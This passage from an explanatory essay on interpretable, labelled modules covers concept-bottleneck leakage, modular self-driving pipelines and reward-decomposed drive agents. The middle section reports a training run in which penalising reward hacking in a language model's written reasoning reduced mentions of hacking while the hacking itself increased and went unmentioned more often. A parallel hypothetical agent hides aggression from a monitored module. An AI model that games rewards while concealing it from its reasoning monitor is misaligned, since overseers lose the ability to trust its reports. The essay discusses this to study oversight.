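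Leakage scores need careful interpretation. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, found that the stability of their measure depends on the classifier used to estimate it. A model can also score low because it ignores its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs, and one had almost no leakage (0.002, against 0.05 to 0.11 for the rest). That design predicted the answer from the image without using its concepts, so they did not have to carry extra information.

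### Readable stages in self-driving cars

Many self-driving cars use a sequence of labelled modules. Perception identifies objects and lanes from sensor data, prediction anticipates what other road users will do, planning chooses a path, and control steers and brakes. Kapse (2026), in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, says that faults are easier to trace in this design than in a single network. If a car runs a red light, an engineer can check whether perception reported the light as green or planning ignored a correct report.

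The claim is plausible because engineers design what passes between the modules. Perception typically outputs a box and a category for each object, and a person can compare both with the camera image. But Kapse's paper is a review that repeats the claim from earlier work, and it includes no experiment on how quickly or accurately engineers find faults. It also describes a drawback of these outputs. A box labelled "pedestrian" leaves out much of the scene, including details that planning might need, and a mistake in perception can spread through every later stage. Designers of concept bottlenecks face the same tradeoff, since a narrow output is easy to check but may omit something important.

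The same module names guarantee much less when the whole system is trained together. In *Self-Supervised Interpretable Sensorimotor Learning via Latent Functional Modularity*, Seong and Shim (2024) built a small robotic car with perception, planning and control modules inside one network, trained to imitate human driving. An extra training term encourages the planning module to make similar decisions in similar situations. An engineer can look for the car's decisions in that module's output, but the output is a list of activations, and the researchers had to train a separate classifier to translate it into decisions a person can read.

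### Training that targets the label

Training a module to match a correct label is very different from training it to avoid an unwelcome one. Many language models, for example, write out their reasoning before they answer, and people read this text as a description of how the model reached its answer. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run in which a penalty for reward hacking also affected this written reasoning. The run was not part of any released model.

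During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled.

Google also examined a comparable run in which the grader no longer had access to the written reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which suggests that the penalty on the reasoning caused the drop in mentions. The figures don't show that the penalty also caused the rise in hacking, because a model may find more loopholes as training goes on, even without the penalty.

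A designer could make the same mistake with a drive module. Suppose an agent has an "aggression" module and its designer penalises the agent whenever the module's output is high. The agent could learn to be less aggressive, or it could learn to keep that output low while another module steers it into fights. Pretraining "find" on correct boxes carries less of this risk, because the module scores best when its output matches those boxes.

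### Labels on drive modules

Drive modules have an important advantage over the modules in a basic module network. Each drive module learns from its own reward, so training compares its output with the quantity in its name after every move. This ties the module to one need, but it does not make the output a reliable forecast, as the "paranoid" agent showed.

The separate signals also reduce the leakage that an incomplete list causes. In a concept bottleneck trained as a whole, errors in the final answer change the concepts, so information missing from the list can end up encoded under the wrong label. In the four-module animal, no module learns from the combined signal. If the designer forgets a need for sleep, training does not push the water module to represent it. The animal will neglect sleep, which is a serious fault, but one that an observer has a fair chance of noticing.

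Adding up the modules' values helps keep the labels accurate. A learned arbiter that observes the environment directly could compensate for a module that does the wrong job, but a sum cannot, because its only inputs are the modules' outputs.

The inputs are the weak point. Each module receives the whole state, just as "find" received the whole sentence through a single word, which leaves room for shortcuts such as finding the water by the food readings. The agents in earlier sections differ on all three points:

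| Agent | Separate training signal for each part? | Inputs limited to the label? | How the parts combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-module animal | Yes | No | Fixed sum |
| Fruit collector with restricted heads | Yes | Yes, apart from position | Fixed sum |
| Fruit collector trained only on the total | No | No | Fixed sum |
| Staples's insect-inspired agent | No | No | Learned priorities |

The labels are best justified in the restricted fruit collector and least justified for the "avoid" and "approach" controllers in Staples's agent. But limiting the inputs works so well for fruit partly because one fruit's location has little to do with another's value. It would work less well for an animal's needs, because meeting one need takes time away from the others.

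Researchers could score drive modules much as Subramanian and colleagues scored theirs, but the correct values would have to come from a simulation because people can't judge them by eye. If the water module gives moving right a value of 0.6, for example, researchers could simulate the move and compare 0.6 with the discounted water reward that follows. Repeating the comparison with the food and water in new places would show whether the module's values depend on the water or on something that used to be near it. If each module learned as if it alone controlled the animal, the water module would have to choose every later move in the simulation.

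Because each module is an opaque network, a good average score would be weak evidence of how it behaves in states outside the test. The animal spends most of its life near its usual patches with its levels near their set points, so the modules get plenty of training in those states. When its water is almost gone and it is in an unfamiliar corner, the "water" label could be as unreliable as "find" was for safety pins.
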